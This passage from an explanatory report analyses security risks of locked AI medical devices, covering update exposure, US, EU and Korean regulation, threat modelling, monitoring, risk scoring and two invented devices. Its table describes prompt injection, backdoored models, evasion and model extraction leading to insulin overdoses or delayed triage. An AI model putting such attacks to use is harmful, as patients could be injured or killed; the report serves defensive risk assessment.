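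With ε at 5 or below, the private models increased the risk of death and other serious outcomes by up to 26% compared with the standard dose. The standard dose reveals no genetic information because it uses none. A hospital that wanted this much privacy would therefore have done better not to use the model. The private models reduced some risks only at ε = 20 or above, where they no longer kept patients' genetic information private.

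This simulation used the privacy methods of 2014 and a fairly small dataset, in which each patient's record has more influence and is harder to hide. *Approximating Functions with Approximate Privacy for Applications in Signal Estimation and Learning* (2023) reports that a newer method performed better on the same warfarin data. Still, dosing models have little accuracy to lose. *Beyond Mean Absolute Error* (2026) reports that properly tested linear models are wrong by about 10 to 11 mg a week on average, even without added noise.

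More recent experiments show that it matters whether the developer protects each record or each patient. If a patient contributed ten ECGs and the developer protected each with ε = 1, the guarantee for the patient is only ε = 10. In Knolle and colleagues' work on memorisation bias, old records still changed many later predictions when the team protected single records at ε = 1. When the team protected whole patients, old records affected at most two later records at any setting in one ECG dataset and none in the other.

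Both kinds of protection made the models worse at diagnosis. The researchers think they overestimated how much protecting whole patients worsened it, because their method kept only one record per patient. Discarding the other records may also explain some of the benefit, since the benefit held even at ε = 1,000, where the formal guarantee is practically worthless.

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a model must lose to protect patients' privacy. In *Nature*, Knolle and colleagues cite recent work in which models with strong privacy guarantees lost little accuracy, whereas Aroua and colleagues conclude that stronger privacy often substantially reduces clinical performance. The amount of data probably explains some of the disagreement, because a pattern found in a million records survives noise that would hide one found in only 20. Accuracy could therefore fall most for patients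 with rare diseases, although their records are also among those a model is most likely to memorise.

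## Protecting and repairing a locked model in service

Every unit that runs the same version of a locked model has the same parameters. The manufacturer can therefore test the version once, and the results apply wherever the device is in use. But if an attacker finds a weakness in one unit, all the others have it too. The weakness remains until the manufacturer has made and validated an update, the regulator has cleared the update where necessary, and hospitals or patients have installed it.

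### One version in many hospitals

Chase and colleagues compare the releases of a locked model to versions of ordinary software, because the manufacturer can test each one against the same data. They add that updating a model through separate releases takes more labour than continual learning and may deliver improvements more slowly.

Because the model's parameters are fixed, a hospital can also extend the stored test-image check to, say, 50 scans every morning and investigate any output that differs from the manufacturer's by more than a rounding error. With an adaptive model, such a difference might only be the result of learning.

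An attacker gets a similar benefit by buying a used unit and practising on it. The attacker still has to reach the target's data, and networks and passwords differ between hospitals, so a shared weakness doesn't make every hospital equally easy to attack. But a second unit of the same version can't provide a second opinion the way a second radiologist can, because two radiologists often make different mistakes, while an altered scan that fools one unit will fool the other.

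The total exposure to a known weakness is roughly

N × (time to make and validate the fix + time for review + average time to install it)

where N is the number of units. Suppose there are 1,000 units, the fix takes 90 days, the review 120 and installation 60. The exposure is then 270,000 device-days. Halving the installation time would save 30,000 device-days, and avoiding the review would save 120,000.

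### From a reported weakness to an installed update

The manufacturer first has to reproduce the error, which is easy with a locked model if someone has kept the input. Explaining the error is harder. Chase and colleagues point out that programmers can trace a fault step by step through ordinary code but not through an AI model, so they can't be completely confident that a fix will always work. Part of their argument is that outputs vary between runs, which applies more to language models than to locked image classifiers, but the rest applies to both.

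Until a fix is ready, the hospital can disconnect the device from the network, have a clinician read every case, or stop using the software.

| Repair | Effect on the model | What the manufacturer must check | New FDA review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the operating system or a software library | None | Outputs on stored test cases stay the same | Usually not |
| Add a signature check or a limit on inputs | None | Genuine scans still get through | Usually not |
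| Retrain the model to resist altered inputs | New parameters | Accuracy for all groups of patients | Often, unless the FDA has approved the change in advance |

The FDA generally doesn't expect a new submission for a change that strengthens security and has no other effect on the device, but retraining a model nearly always has other effects. Two versions that are each right for 90% of patients can disagree about as many as 20% of them, so retraining to counter a rare attack could change the diagnosis of many patients who weren't targeted.

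A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for some changes before it makes them. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and updates that follow the plan need no new submission. The model stays locked between updates. RAPS (2024) reports that the FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, with a new section on version control. The current version dates from 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

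For instance, a plan could allow the manufacturer to retrain the same network on newly discovered kinds of altered image, provided the retrained network still detects at least 90% of cancers in a fixed test set. In the example above, this would remove the 120 days of review but not the 90 days of development and testing. The plan wouldn't help if the repair required a kind of model it didn't mention.

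Installing patches can also take a long time. Mitra and colleagues cite a 2022 FBI notice reporting that about 53% of connected medical and other smart devices in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities. This figure isn't specific to AI and doesn't measure how long each flaw had been there. It could mean that a typical device is unpatched for about half its life, or that half the devices are never patched. Mitra and colleagues also cite a study that found 993 vulnerabilities in medical devices and related software, 160 of which had public attack code. Hospitals aren't always to blame for the delay, since 14 of the 36 flaws that Hallajiyan and colleagues confirmed had no patch.

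An attacker who can install software could also undo an update by reinstalling the vulnerable version, which the device would accept because the manufacturer's signature on it is still valid. The device can prevent this by refusing any version older than its current one. However, a hospital may have good reason to return to the old model if the new one performs badly on its patients. The manufacturer could then reissue the old model under a new version number, after deciding that the security risk is acceptable.

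Quantum computers are a further risk for devices that stay in use for decades. Chase and colleagues warn that a sufficiently powerful one could break the signature methods in common use, which would let an attacker forge updates. Manufacturers can switch to newer methods, but these may need more memory and power than a small device has. If an implant can't be reprogrammed from outside the body, replacing its signature method would require a medical procedure.

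### What American law requires

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets legally binding requirements for any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must list the device's software components and have a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after release. It must also keep the device reasonably secure and provide patches, on a regular schedule for ordinary flaws and as soon as possible for critical ones. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), failing to keep the device secure in this way is a prohibited act.

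These requirements apply to submissions made since 29 March 2023. They therefore don't cover a locked model that the FDA cleared in 2021 and that hasn't needed a new submission since, although its manufacturer must still meet the general rules on quality and safety.

The FDA's nonbinding guidance, reissued in February 2026, explicitly covers AI devices and also applies to devices with no network connection. The FDA recommends matching the amount of security documentation to the security risk, which can differ from the clinical risk of a software error. A simple unconnected thermometer needs little documentation, but much more if its readings automatically control a treatment.

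A company may use another method if it can persuade the reviewer to accept it, but most would probably prefer to follow such guidance. Jung and Son (2026), in *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, therefore go slightly too far in arguing that manufacturers must follow it in practice to get a device authorised. Hogan Lovells has seen a sharp rise in the FDA's security questions about AI devices, and some companies were surprised to get detailed questions about products whose only connection was a USB port.

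The FDA's 2016 guidance gives manufacturers a reason to fix flaws quickly in devices already in use. If a flaw poses an unacceptable risk but hasn't seriously harmed anyone, the agency doesn't intend to enforce one of its reporting rules against a manufacturer that warns customers within 30 days, fixes the flaw within 60 days, and takes part in an industry group that shares information about threats. Sixty days may be enough to patch software, but it is a short time to retrain and revalidate a model.

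The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Device Software Functions*, lists data poisoning, model inversion and stealing, evasion, data leakage, overfitting, bias and performance drift as AI threats. The last three also happen without an attacker, but an attacker can cause or exploit them. The guidance doesn't name prompt injection or energy-latency attacks. It was still a draft at the start of October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version will contain recommendations that aren't legally binding.

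### CR515 and its 15 threat types

AAMI's *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning* (2025), usually called CR515:2025, covers threats specific to machine learning, from data collection to maintenance. AAMI is an American association that writes standards for medical devices. CR515 lists 15 types of threat, and Hogan Lovells' summary gives these examples:

| Threat in CR515 | When it can affect a locked model | Closest term in the FDA's draft |
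|---|---|---|
| Data and model poisoning | Mostly before release, or through a changed model file | Data poisoning |
| Adversarial evasion | In service | Model evasion |
| Model inversion and membership inference | In service, or whenever someone has a copy | Model inversion, data leakage |
| Tampering with outputs | In service | None |
| Compromised software libraries or other components | Before release or in an update | None |

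In the trade magazine *24x7*, Arnett reports that the FDA recognised CR515, effective 19 February 2026. Manufacturers can now declare in a submission that they have followed it, but they don't have to. Eric Henry, a compliance consultant whom Arnett interviewed, has seen FDA reviewers and inspectors cite other supposedly optional standards when faulting a company's work.

Henry also cautions that AAMI publishes consensus reports like CR515 quickly, with less review than a full standard, and that this one doesn't explain how its advice fits into the usual process for developing medical software. Two manufacturers could both claim to follow it and do quite different things. He recommends building on IEC 81001-5-1, an established software security standard, and adding CR515 where it applies.

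### Europe's rules and the exemption for unchanged devices

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021 and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation since May 2022. Both are binding and treat security as part of general safety. Manufacturers must develop their software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and specify the minimum protection that the hospital's computers and network need.

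Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the manufacturer must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause errors, and attacks on confidentiality. AI medical devices generally count as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them before sale.

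Article 15 of the AI Act won't apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set that date when it amended the Act in July, partly because technical standards were lacking. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, explains that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management. Manufacturers therefore have no harmonised standard yet for Article 15's security requirements.

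Whether medical devices should be subject to both sets of rules is controversial. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that the industry wanted to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. Makers of industrial machinery won such an arrangement, but device makers did not. The European Commission can still waive individual AI Act requirements where device law already gives equal protection. A separate proposal from its health department would take medical AI out of the high-risk rules altogether. Before the July amendment passed, DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* described that proposal as under negotiation.

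The exemption for older products matters most for locked models. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the rules apply can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as its design stays the same. A hospital could therefore buy a new unit in 2029 that has never had to comply with Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which may cover those used in some public hospitals.

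A significant design change ends the exemption. If retraining a model to fix a weakness counts as such a change, manufacturers would have to put the whole product through the AI Act's assessment, so some might decide not to retrain. American law creates a milder version of this problem, because a repair that needs a new submission can bring an older device under section 524B.

### Reporting attacks in Korea

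Korea requires manufacturers to report attacks that may not be reportable under American or European device law. According to Jung and Son, who compared ten legal and guidance documents from the three jurisdictions, a manufacturer must tell the Korean ministry, healthcare providers and users about any "electronic intrusion", including hacking, viruses and denial-of-service attacks, that affects a digital device's safety, efficacy or performance. Device regulators in the United States and the EU require reports of an attack only if it meets their criteria for harm to patients, though European network-security law separately requires some organisations to report serious incidents.

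If someone altered ten mammograms and radiologists caught every change, a Korean manufacturer that learned of it would probably have to report it. Other hospitals could then check their own systems. Even Korea's definition of a reportable incident might not cover someone who copies a model by querying it, since that doesn't affect how the device works.

Korea is less demanding about AI before a device goes on sale. Its security guideline mentions "AI security" but gives no specific requirements, although a 2025 guideline on generative devices recommends identifying threats specific to those devices. According to Jung and Son, one common cause of gaps in all three systems is that manufacturers assess risk mainly under ISO 14971, which concerns harm to patients, so they may set aside a threat they don't expect to injure anyone. The study compared only written rules, and Jung and Son expect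 Korean practice to fall short of the law.

### Finding weaknesses before release

Using data up to April 2025, Mitra and colleagues found that the summaries for over 65% of AI devices described no security assessment or an inadequate one. Some manufacturers of the remaining devices used proprietary methods that outsiders can't judge. No summary mentioned a security assessment until 2014, but mentions have become more common since. Because the overall figure includes many older devices, it probably makes current practice look worse than it is.

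The researchers mainly criticize existing methods for examining the device's own hardware and software but overlooking how an attacker could reach the model through other equipment. They propose starting from a diagram of the whole system that shows which parts control others and what information comes back. An analyst then traces how a known flaw in any part could lead to a dangerous action. For a dosing app, this would include flaws in the phone's operating system, even if the app contained no errors.

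This is a form of threat modelling, which means working out in advance what an attacker could do and how to stop it. Chase and colleagues recommend paying particular attention to trust boundaries, the points where data passes between parts of a system under different control, such as a hospital's archive and a manufacturer's cloud.

The manufacturer then has to test its own device by attacking it. Chase and colleagues suggest adding altered inputs to the automated tests to catch the more obvious problems, and having specialists look for unusual behaviour that those tests would miss. Their advice draws on a literature review and interviews with manufacturers, hospitals and security companies, so it reflects practitioners' judgement more than measured results.

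These test results remain true of a locked version of the model, but they cover only the attacks that the testers tried. The manufacturer therefore needs to test the released version again as new attacks appear.

### Logging and monitoring

A useful log records the time, the model version, a hash of the input, the output, the inference time, and the account that sent the request. To rerun a suspicious case, investigators also need the original input. The log can reveal patients' diagnoses, and an intruder may try to erase it, so the hospital should restrict access and keep a copy on another system.

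Software can also monitor overall results for changes. Suppose a device reads 200 scans a day and normally flags 10% of them. The daily count of flagged scans will average 20, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.2. If an attack halves the rate, the count will fall to about 10, which is 2.4 standard deviations below normal and could be chance. After a week, the total would be about 70 instead of 140, more than six standard deviations below normal. Monitoring these totals would not detect an attack on one patient.

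A locked model stays the same while its surroundings change, so a shift in the pattern can come from a new scanner or a different mix of patients as well as from an attack. The morning test scans help distinguish these causes. If their outputs have changed, something is wrong with the model or its software. If they haven't, the cause is more likely to be in the incoming data.

One hospital may see too few cases to recognise an attack that the device's manufacturer could detect in results from hundreds of sites. But collecting those results centrally requires agreements about patient data, and the database becomes another target for attackers.

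### Who is responsible for what

| Party | Main duties | What it usually can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Model threats, test the device, watch for new flaws, release signed updates | See or secure each hospital's network |
| Hospital | Install updates, control accounts and network access, keep logs, maintain a fallback | Inspect or repair the model |
| Cloud provider | Secure the buildings, the physical servers and whatever else the contract assigns to it | Judge whether an outage or a wrong result endangers a patient |

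The division of security responsibilities is least clear in the cloud. If a manufacturer rents basic computing capacity, it has to secure the operating system and everything that runs on it. If it rents a ready-made platform, the provider does more of this work. The hospital usually sees the product as a finished service that the manufacturer runs. Chase and colleagues note that the manufacturer then becomes partly the device's operator as well as its maker, and that it can test a cloud provider's systems only as far as the provider allows.

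They also describe cloud providers as unregulated. That is broadly true under device law, although the EU's network-security rules cover many of these providers. Contracts therefore have to specify who installs patches, who keeps logs, and how quickly each party must report an incident.

Hospitals have some influence when they buy a device. Henry advises them to ask which threats the manufacturer modelled, what it assumed about incoming data, what the device logs, how the manufacturer tests and delivers updates, and what happens if an update changes the model's behaviour. These questions matter more because, as he notes, the FDA doesn't normally inspect hospitals. A patient who uses a dosing app at home has no security department to ask them, so the manufacturer has to make updates simple and the default settings safe.

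Responsibility is also unclear once the manufacturer stops supporting a product. Chase and colleagues found that common descriptions of the AI life cycle barely cover this stage, and it didn't come up in any of their interviews. An unsupported locked model may keep working normally for years, but nobody will repair its weaknesses. The hospital has to isolate the device, replace it or accept the risk. It can make that choice in time only if the manufacturer announces the end of support well in advance.

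## How harm to patients differs between the attacks

Two attacks can breach the same security goal, such as integrity, and do very different amounts of harm. If an insulin pump acts on a false glucose reading, the patient may be in danger within an hour. If a false label moves a scan down a doctor's reading list, the patient may come to no harm, because the doctor will still read it.

### Turning a security risk into a safety risk

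Under ISO 14971, manufacturers rate a risk by the severity of the harm and its probability, but they can't predict the probability of a deliberate attack from failure records. Freyer, Jahed and colleagues (2024) write in *Consideration of Cybersecurity Risks in the Benefit-Risk Analysis of Medical Devices* that the standard allows manufacturers to rate security risks in words, because numbers are often unavailable.

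The American standard AAMI SW96, published in 2023, applies the ISO 14971 process to deliberate harm. If a security risk is still unacceptable after the manufacturer has reduced it, SW96 calls for weighing it against the device's benefits. Of the 34 laws, standards and guidance documents that Freyer and colleagues reviewed, only eight offered a method or example for this step, and at least three of those methods weren't designed for security.

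Pohjosaho, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *A modular risk management framework for integrating cybersecurity and patient safety*, propose a specific method. Security analysts rate a weakness by its exploitability, which depends on the access, skill and privileges an attacker needs, and by whether anyone would notice the attack in time to respond. If the weakness could injure a patient, these ratings replace the two probabilities in the safety calculation, P₁ (that the hazardous situation arises) and P₂ (that it leads to injury):

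probability of harm = exploitability × chance that nobody notices in time

A safety analyst rates the severity separately, on clinical grounds.

In one example, researchers found in 2015 that anyone on a hospital's network could change an infusion pump's drug library, which sets the highest and lowest doses the pump will deliver. The attack was easy, no alarm would have alerted staff, and a wrong dose could kill, so the risk was unacceptable. The remedy in the example is for the pump to reject unsigned changes, return to its last valid settings and sound an alarm. That creates a new risk, because an attacker could send bad updates repeatedly until the pump locks up and interrupts treatment.

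Multiplying the scores is useful for ranking risks, but the result isn't a real probability. Suppose a manufacturer scores exploitability at 0.8 and the chance of an attack going unnoticed at 0.9. The result, 0.72, is closer to the chance of harm once a capable attacker has chosen a particular pump than to the share of pumps that will injure someone, since nobody will attack most of them. Noticing an attack also doesn't always prevent injury, because a patient who spots an overdose ten minutes later still has the drug in their body. Pohjosaho and colleagues evaluated the framework by analysing its structure, so it is unknown whether manufacturers who use it make better decisions.

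### What a vulnerability score leaves out

Security teams often rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each one a score from 0 to 10. Version 3 combines the effects on confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as follows:

impact = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

CVSS version 3 gives a high impact the same weight, 0.56, for confidentiality, integrity and availability. A flaw that lets an attacker read all of a device's data therefore gets the same score as one that lets the attacker change all of it, typically 7.5 if the flaw is easy to exploit over a network. In a device that controls insulin, the flaw that lets an attacker change data is far more dangerous.

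MITRE developed a supplement to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for medical devices under contract to the FDA. The supplement, *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (Coley and Chase, 2019), keeps the CVSS formula but adds questions about six kinds of data: patient details, diagnosis and monitoring, treatment, clinical workflow, system secrets such as passwords, and anything else sensitive. For each kind, the analyst asks whether an attacker could read it, change it or block access to it. The rubric flags changing data or blocking access to it as a possible threat to patient safety, which may need a separate hazard analysis. It flags reading data as a possible threat only when the data are system secrets.

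Under these rules, a falsified glucose reading and a blocked scan each get a safety flag, but membership inference doesn't. Copying a model probably doesn't either, since its parameters fit best under "anything else sensitive". Coley and Chase acknowledge that the rubric doesn't settle how to rate indirect effects. For example, someone who reads a hospital's schedule could learn when and where a patient will have a procedure and use that to plan an attack.

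The FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification Decision* describes pilot tests with four manufacturers. When teams used the rubric to rescore six known flaws, three changed category. One rose from medium (5.3) to high (8.0) because the team considered effects that the researcher who reported the flaw hadn't mentioned. The other two fell. The participants thought the new scores were more accurate in every case, but nobody compared the scores with actual harm to patients.

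### Attack trees that end in injuries

An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it branching out below. *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* (Straw, Polamarasetty and Jaafar, 2026) presents one tree for each security goal and extends the branches to possible injuries. In its imagined scenario, an abusive partner attacks a victim who uses a connected insulin pump and hearing aids. The partner may own the account or know the password, and so may need no technical skill.

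In the integrity tree, the partner edits old glucose readings so they no longer match the victim's symptoms, which makes the victim doubt their own experience. Changing only the times of the readings could also lead to wrong treatment, because the readings would no longer match the victim's mealtimes. In the availability tree, the partner jams the pump's signal, drains its battery, or causes small dosing errors for long enough to damage the eyes and kidneys. In the confidentiality tree, the partner uses the hearing aids' Bluetooth signal to detect when the victim leaves home, which could prevent an escape.

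The trees show what could happen but not how likely it is. They also show that the three categories overlap. Straw and colleagues classify repeated overdoses under availability, although changing a dose also breaches integrity. Any ranking of the three categories therefore depends partly on how the analyst labels each attack.

### Whether clinicians catch wrong AI output

Clinicians may not catch a wrong result, although many risk assessments assume that they will. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes evidence for this from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed that the suggested ratings they saw came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40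 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A wrong rating doesn't always mean a missed cancer, because some categories differ only in how soon the patient should return. Still, even very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the AI suggested a wrong one.

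The effect was much smaller in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people interpreting X-rays. Correct AI feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points (9.6 among students). These participants gave an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have protected them, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

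Doctors who read an image correctly can still follow wrong AI advice when deciding how to manage the patient. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, trainee doctors assessed breast images alongside wrong AI estimates of risk. They changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of the cases where they had put the image in the correct category. Warnings may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable.

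No attacker chose the errors in these experiments. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which gave an alert reader many chances to become suspicious. An attacker could instead change only one result in a thousand, choosing borderline cases and always pushing the answer towards "healthy". If the attacker had forged the scan, the reader would have no correct image to compare with the AI's answer.

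Other attacks, such as random bit flips that make the model's answers nonsensical, would be easier to catch. The experiments are therefore most relevant to attacks that produce a few plausible errors.

### What adverse events and recalls show

Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460 adverse events reported to the FDA between 2015 and 2024 for devices with machine learning. About 92% were malfunctions and 7.8% were injuries. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study of 691 devices, counted 489 events: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. These involved only 36 of the devices. The other 655 may be safer, or their users may not have reported problems.

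The most common problem in Mitra and colleagues' data was poor image quality, with 421 reports. Another 295 reports didn't specify a problem, and 103 described false negatives, in which the device missed something. Mitra's team also cite a study by Lyell and colleagues in which over 80% of events involved data acquisition. Bad inputs are therefore already a familiar fault, and staff who encounter a falsified input may blame the sensor. The 80% figure doesn't show that attackers prefer to target inputs.

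The reports may not show whether an attack or a fault occurred. In one report from 2024, the AI in a heart monitor classified an episode of atrial fibrillation as false. A successful evasion attack could have led to the same report.

Recalls better show how many patients one flaw can reach. A fault that could make a diabetes app log the same glucose reading twice affected 126,271 units, while a recall of a heart-monitoring kit affected eight. Mitra and colleagues also describe two recalls of insulin pumps over security flaws. One, in the FDA's most serious class, affected over 90,000 users. The other affected over 64,000 pumps whose settings a stranger nearby might have been able to change. Both recalls concerned what an attacker could do, and neither flaw was in an AI model.

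Mitra's team examined 140 records of published vulnerabilities related to medical devices from 1999 to 2018. The most common flaws included poor password handling, weak access controls and memory errors, and 18 of the vulnerabilities had public attack code. An attacker could use any of these flaws to reach an AI model without knowing how the model works.

### Evidence of real attacks

Mitra and colleagues describe some recalls and adverse events individually, but none of these was a confirmed attack on an AI model. In 2024, Elnawawy and colleagues knew of no real attack on a glucose management system. The closest known cases, such as the ransomware attack on Elekta, involve other parts of medical systems. Straw and colleagues cite British media reports of a person who assaulted their partner by remotely giving the partner an overdose through a connected insulin pump.

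A lack of reports is weak evidence that attacks don't happen, because someone has to recognise an attack before they can report it. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* notes that device problems can go unreported because staff don't connect the event with the device, don't know how to report it, or work in places where people rarely report anything. According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, a 2025 study, it is also unclear how well the FDA's database captures problems specific to AI.

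Investigators can miss an attack even at the scene. Straw and colleagues staged a death from a remote insulin overdose, using a dummy with the pump still attached, and asked police and forensic practitioners to find possible causes. The participants routinely overlooked the medical devices.

Some simple statistics show how much depends on recognition. If nobody has reported an attack in n device-years of use, and people would recognise and report a share r of attacks, then the highest attack rate consistent with the silence, at 95% confidence, is about

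3 / (n × r)

For 1,000 devices used for three years, n is 3,000 device-years. With no reported attacks, the rate is probably below 0.1% per device per year if people would report every attack, but it could be as high as 10% if they would report only one in a hundred. Frequent, obvious attacks are therefore unlikely, but the absence of reports is little evidence against subtle ones and can't be used to predict what attackers will do next year.

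### Two invented devices

How much harm an attack does depends largely on whether the device acts on the model's output or only advises, whether anyone can see the error, how much time there is to correct it, what the fallback is, and how many patients the attack reaches at once. Two invented devices show how these factors combine.

The first is an automatic insulin system. A sensor sends a glucose reading to a phone app every five minutes, a locked model in the app calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it without asking the patient. The app also has a language-model chat assistant that can change the target glucose level. According to Mitra and colleagues, the automated insulin systems on the market in 2025 didn't use machine learning, but developers were expected to add it soon.

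The second is a triage tool on a hospital server. A locked model labels each brain scan "urgent" or "routine", and a language model can change the label after reading the referral letter. A doctor reads every scan, urgent ones after 15 minutes and routine ones after six hours. Without the tool, the doctor would read the scans in order of arrival, and each would wait about two hours.

| Attack and device | Immediate effect | Path to injury | Speed | Visibility | Reach |
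|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, insulin | Model misjudges slightly altered readings | Wrong dose | An hour or more | Low until symptoms start | Usually one patient |
| Evasion, triage | Urgent scan gets a routine label | Late treatment | Hours | Low until a doctor reads the scan | One patient per altered scan |
| False data, insulin | Model responds to high glucose that isn't real | Overdose | About an hour | Low until symptoms start | Usually one patient |
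| False data, triage | Forged scan replaces the real one | Wrong diagnosis, because the doctor sees the forgery too | Hours to months | Very low | Any scan the attacker can intercept |
| Changed model, insulin | Model miscalculates doses | Repeated overdoses or underdoses | Hours | High if doses are erratic, low with a backdoor | One phone, or every user through a malicious update |
| Changed model, triage | Model mislabels scans | Late treatment | Hours | High if labels are random, low with a backdoor | One hospital, or every customer through an update |
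| Changed output, insulin | Pump receives a different dose | Overdose or underdose | About an hour | Low if the screen shows the original dose | Usually one patient |
| Changed output, triage | Server changes the label after inference | Late treatment | Hours | Low until a doctor reads the scan | Any scan on the server |
| Prompt injection, insulin | Assistant lowers the target glucose | Repeated small overdoses | Hours to days | Moderate, if the app displays the target | Everyone whose assistant reads the text |
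| Prompt injection, triage | Letter makes an urgent case look routine | Late treatment | Hours | Low until a doctor reads the scan | One patient per letter |
| Delay or outage, insulin | Model stops calculating doses | Dangerously high glucose if there is no fallback | Hours | High with an alarm, low without | One phone |
| Delay or outage, triage | Scans lose their labels | Late treatment for urgent cases | Hours | Low if an unlabelled scan looks routine | Every patient in the queue |
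| Model extraction, both | None | A later attack, or use of an untested copy | Weeks or longer | Very low | Potentially every unit of that version |
| Inversion or membership inference, both | Private facts leak | None through the device, but possible blackmail or abuse | Unpredictable | Very low | Mainly people in the training data |

Most of the integrity attacks on the insulin system cause a wrong dose, so one good safeguard can protect against several of them. Suppose a patient's glucose is 110 mg/dL, which is also the target, and one unit of insulin lowers it by 50 mg/dL. A false reading of 250 makes the model set a dose of (250 − 110)/50 = 2.8 units, enough to lower glucose by 140. The patient would need sugar quickly to avoid a severe and possibly fatal low.

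If the pump refused to deliver more than one unit an hour, the first dose would lower the patient's glucose to about 60. That is too low, but a patient who is awake can usually correct it by eating. The limit would have to run on the pump itself, where an attacker who controlled the phone couldn't change it. It would only delay further harm, because the pump could deliver another unit after another hour of false readings.

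With the triage tool, a doctor later reads the scan, which removes much of the danger but can't undo the delay. A six-hour wait may make no difference to a patient with a slow-growing tumour, but it could leave a patient with a stroke permanently disabled. Automation bias could also make the doctor less likely to notice a small bleed if the word "routine" appears beside the scan. The hospital could hide the label until the doctor has recorded a first opinion.

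### Where the usual ranking fails

People who assess medical devices commonly rank integrity first for patient safety, then availability, then confidentiality. This ranking suits the insulin system if it has a good fallback. When the model stops, the pump can sound an alarm and return to a preset background dose, which is much safer than a large overdose.

Without that fallback, an attack on availability can do more harm than one on integrity. If the pump has a strict dose limit but stops when the model does, a single false reading would cause mildly low blood sugar, but an overnight outage with no alarm could cause ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood from a lack of insulin.

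The number of patients affected can also reverse which attack does more harm. Suppose 20 stroke patients pass through the triage queue during an attack, and each extra hour of waiting gives a patient a 2% chance of lasting injury. Changing one patient's label from urgent to routine adds 5.75 hours to that patient's wait, for an expected 0.115 injuries. An outage that returns all the scans to arrival order adds 1.75 hours per patient, but it affects all 20, for an expected 0.7 injuries. The outage is about six times as harmful in total, although the false label is worse for the patient who gets it. An attacker who could mislabel all 20 scans would do the most harm, with an expected 2.3 injuries.

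Confidentiality ranks last because reading data doesn't change anyone's treatment. However, an attacker who steals the manufacturer's signing key can send a malicious update to every insulin system, which is why the MITRE rubric makes an exception for system secrets. Stolen information can also make an attack on one patient more precise. Mitra and colleagues used a language model to draft an attack on an insulin-dosing app, in which the attacker uses model inversion to work out which false reading would cause dangerously low glucose. Nobody carried out that attack, so it only illustrates how a privacy breach could contribute to an overdose.

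The ranking also depends on what counts as harm. The FDA's 2016 guidance on devices already in use doesn't count the loss of confidential information as patient harm, but ISO 14971, as Freyer and colleagues describe it, includes uncontrolled access to data as a harm that a security breach can cause. For someone hiding from an abusive partner, a leaked location could be more dangerous than a day without the triage tool. A leak is also harder to undo than many other breaches, since a hospital can restore a server or reinstall a model but can't make a diagnosis secret again.
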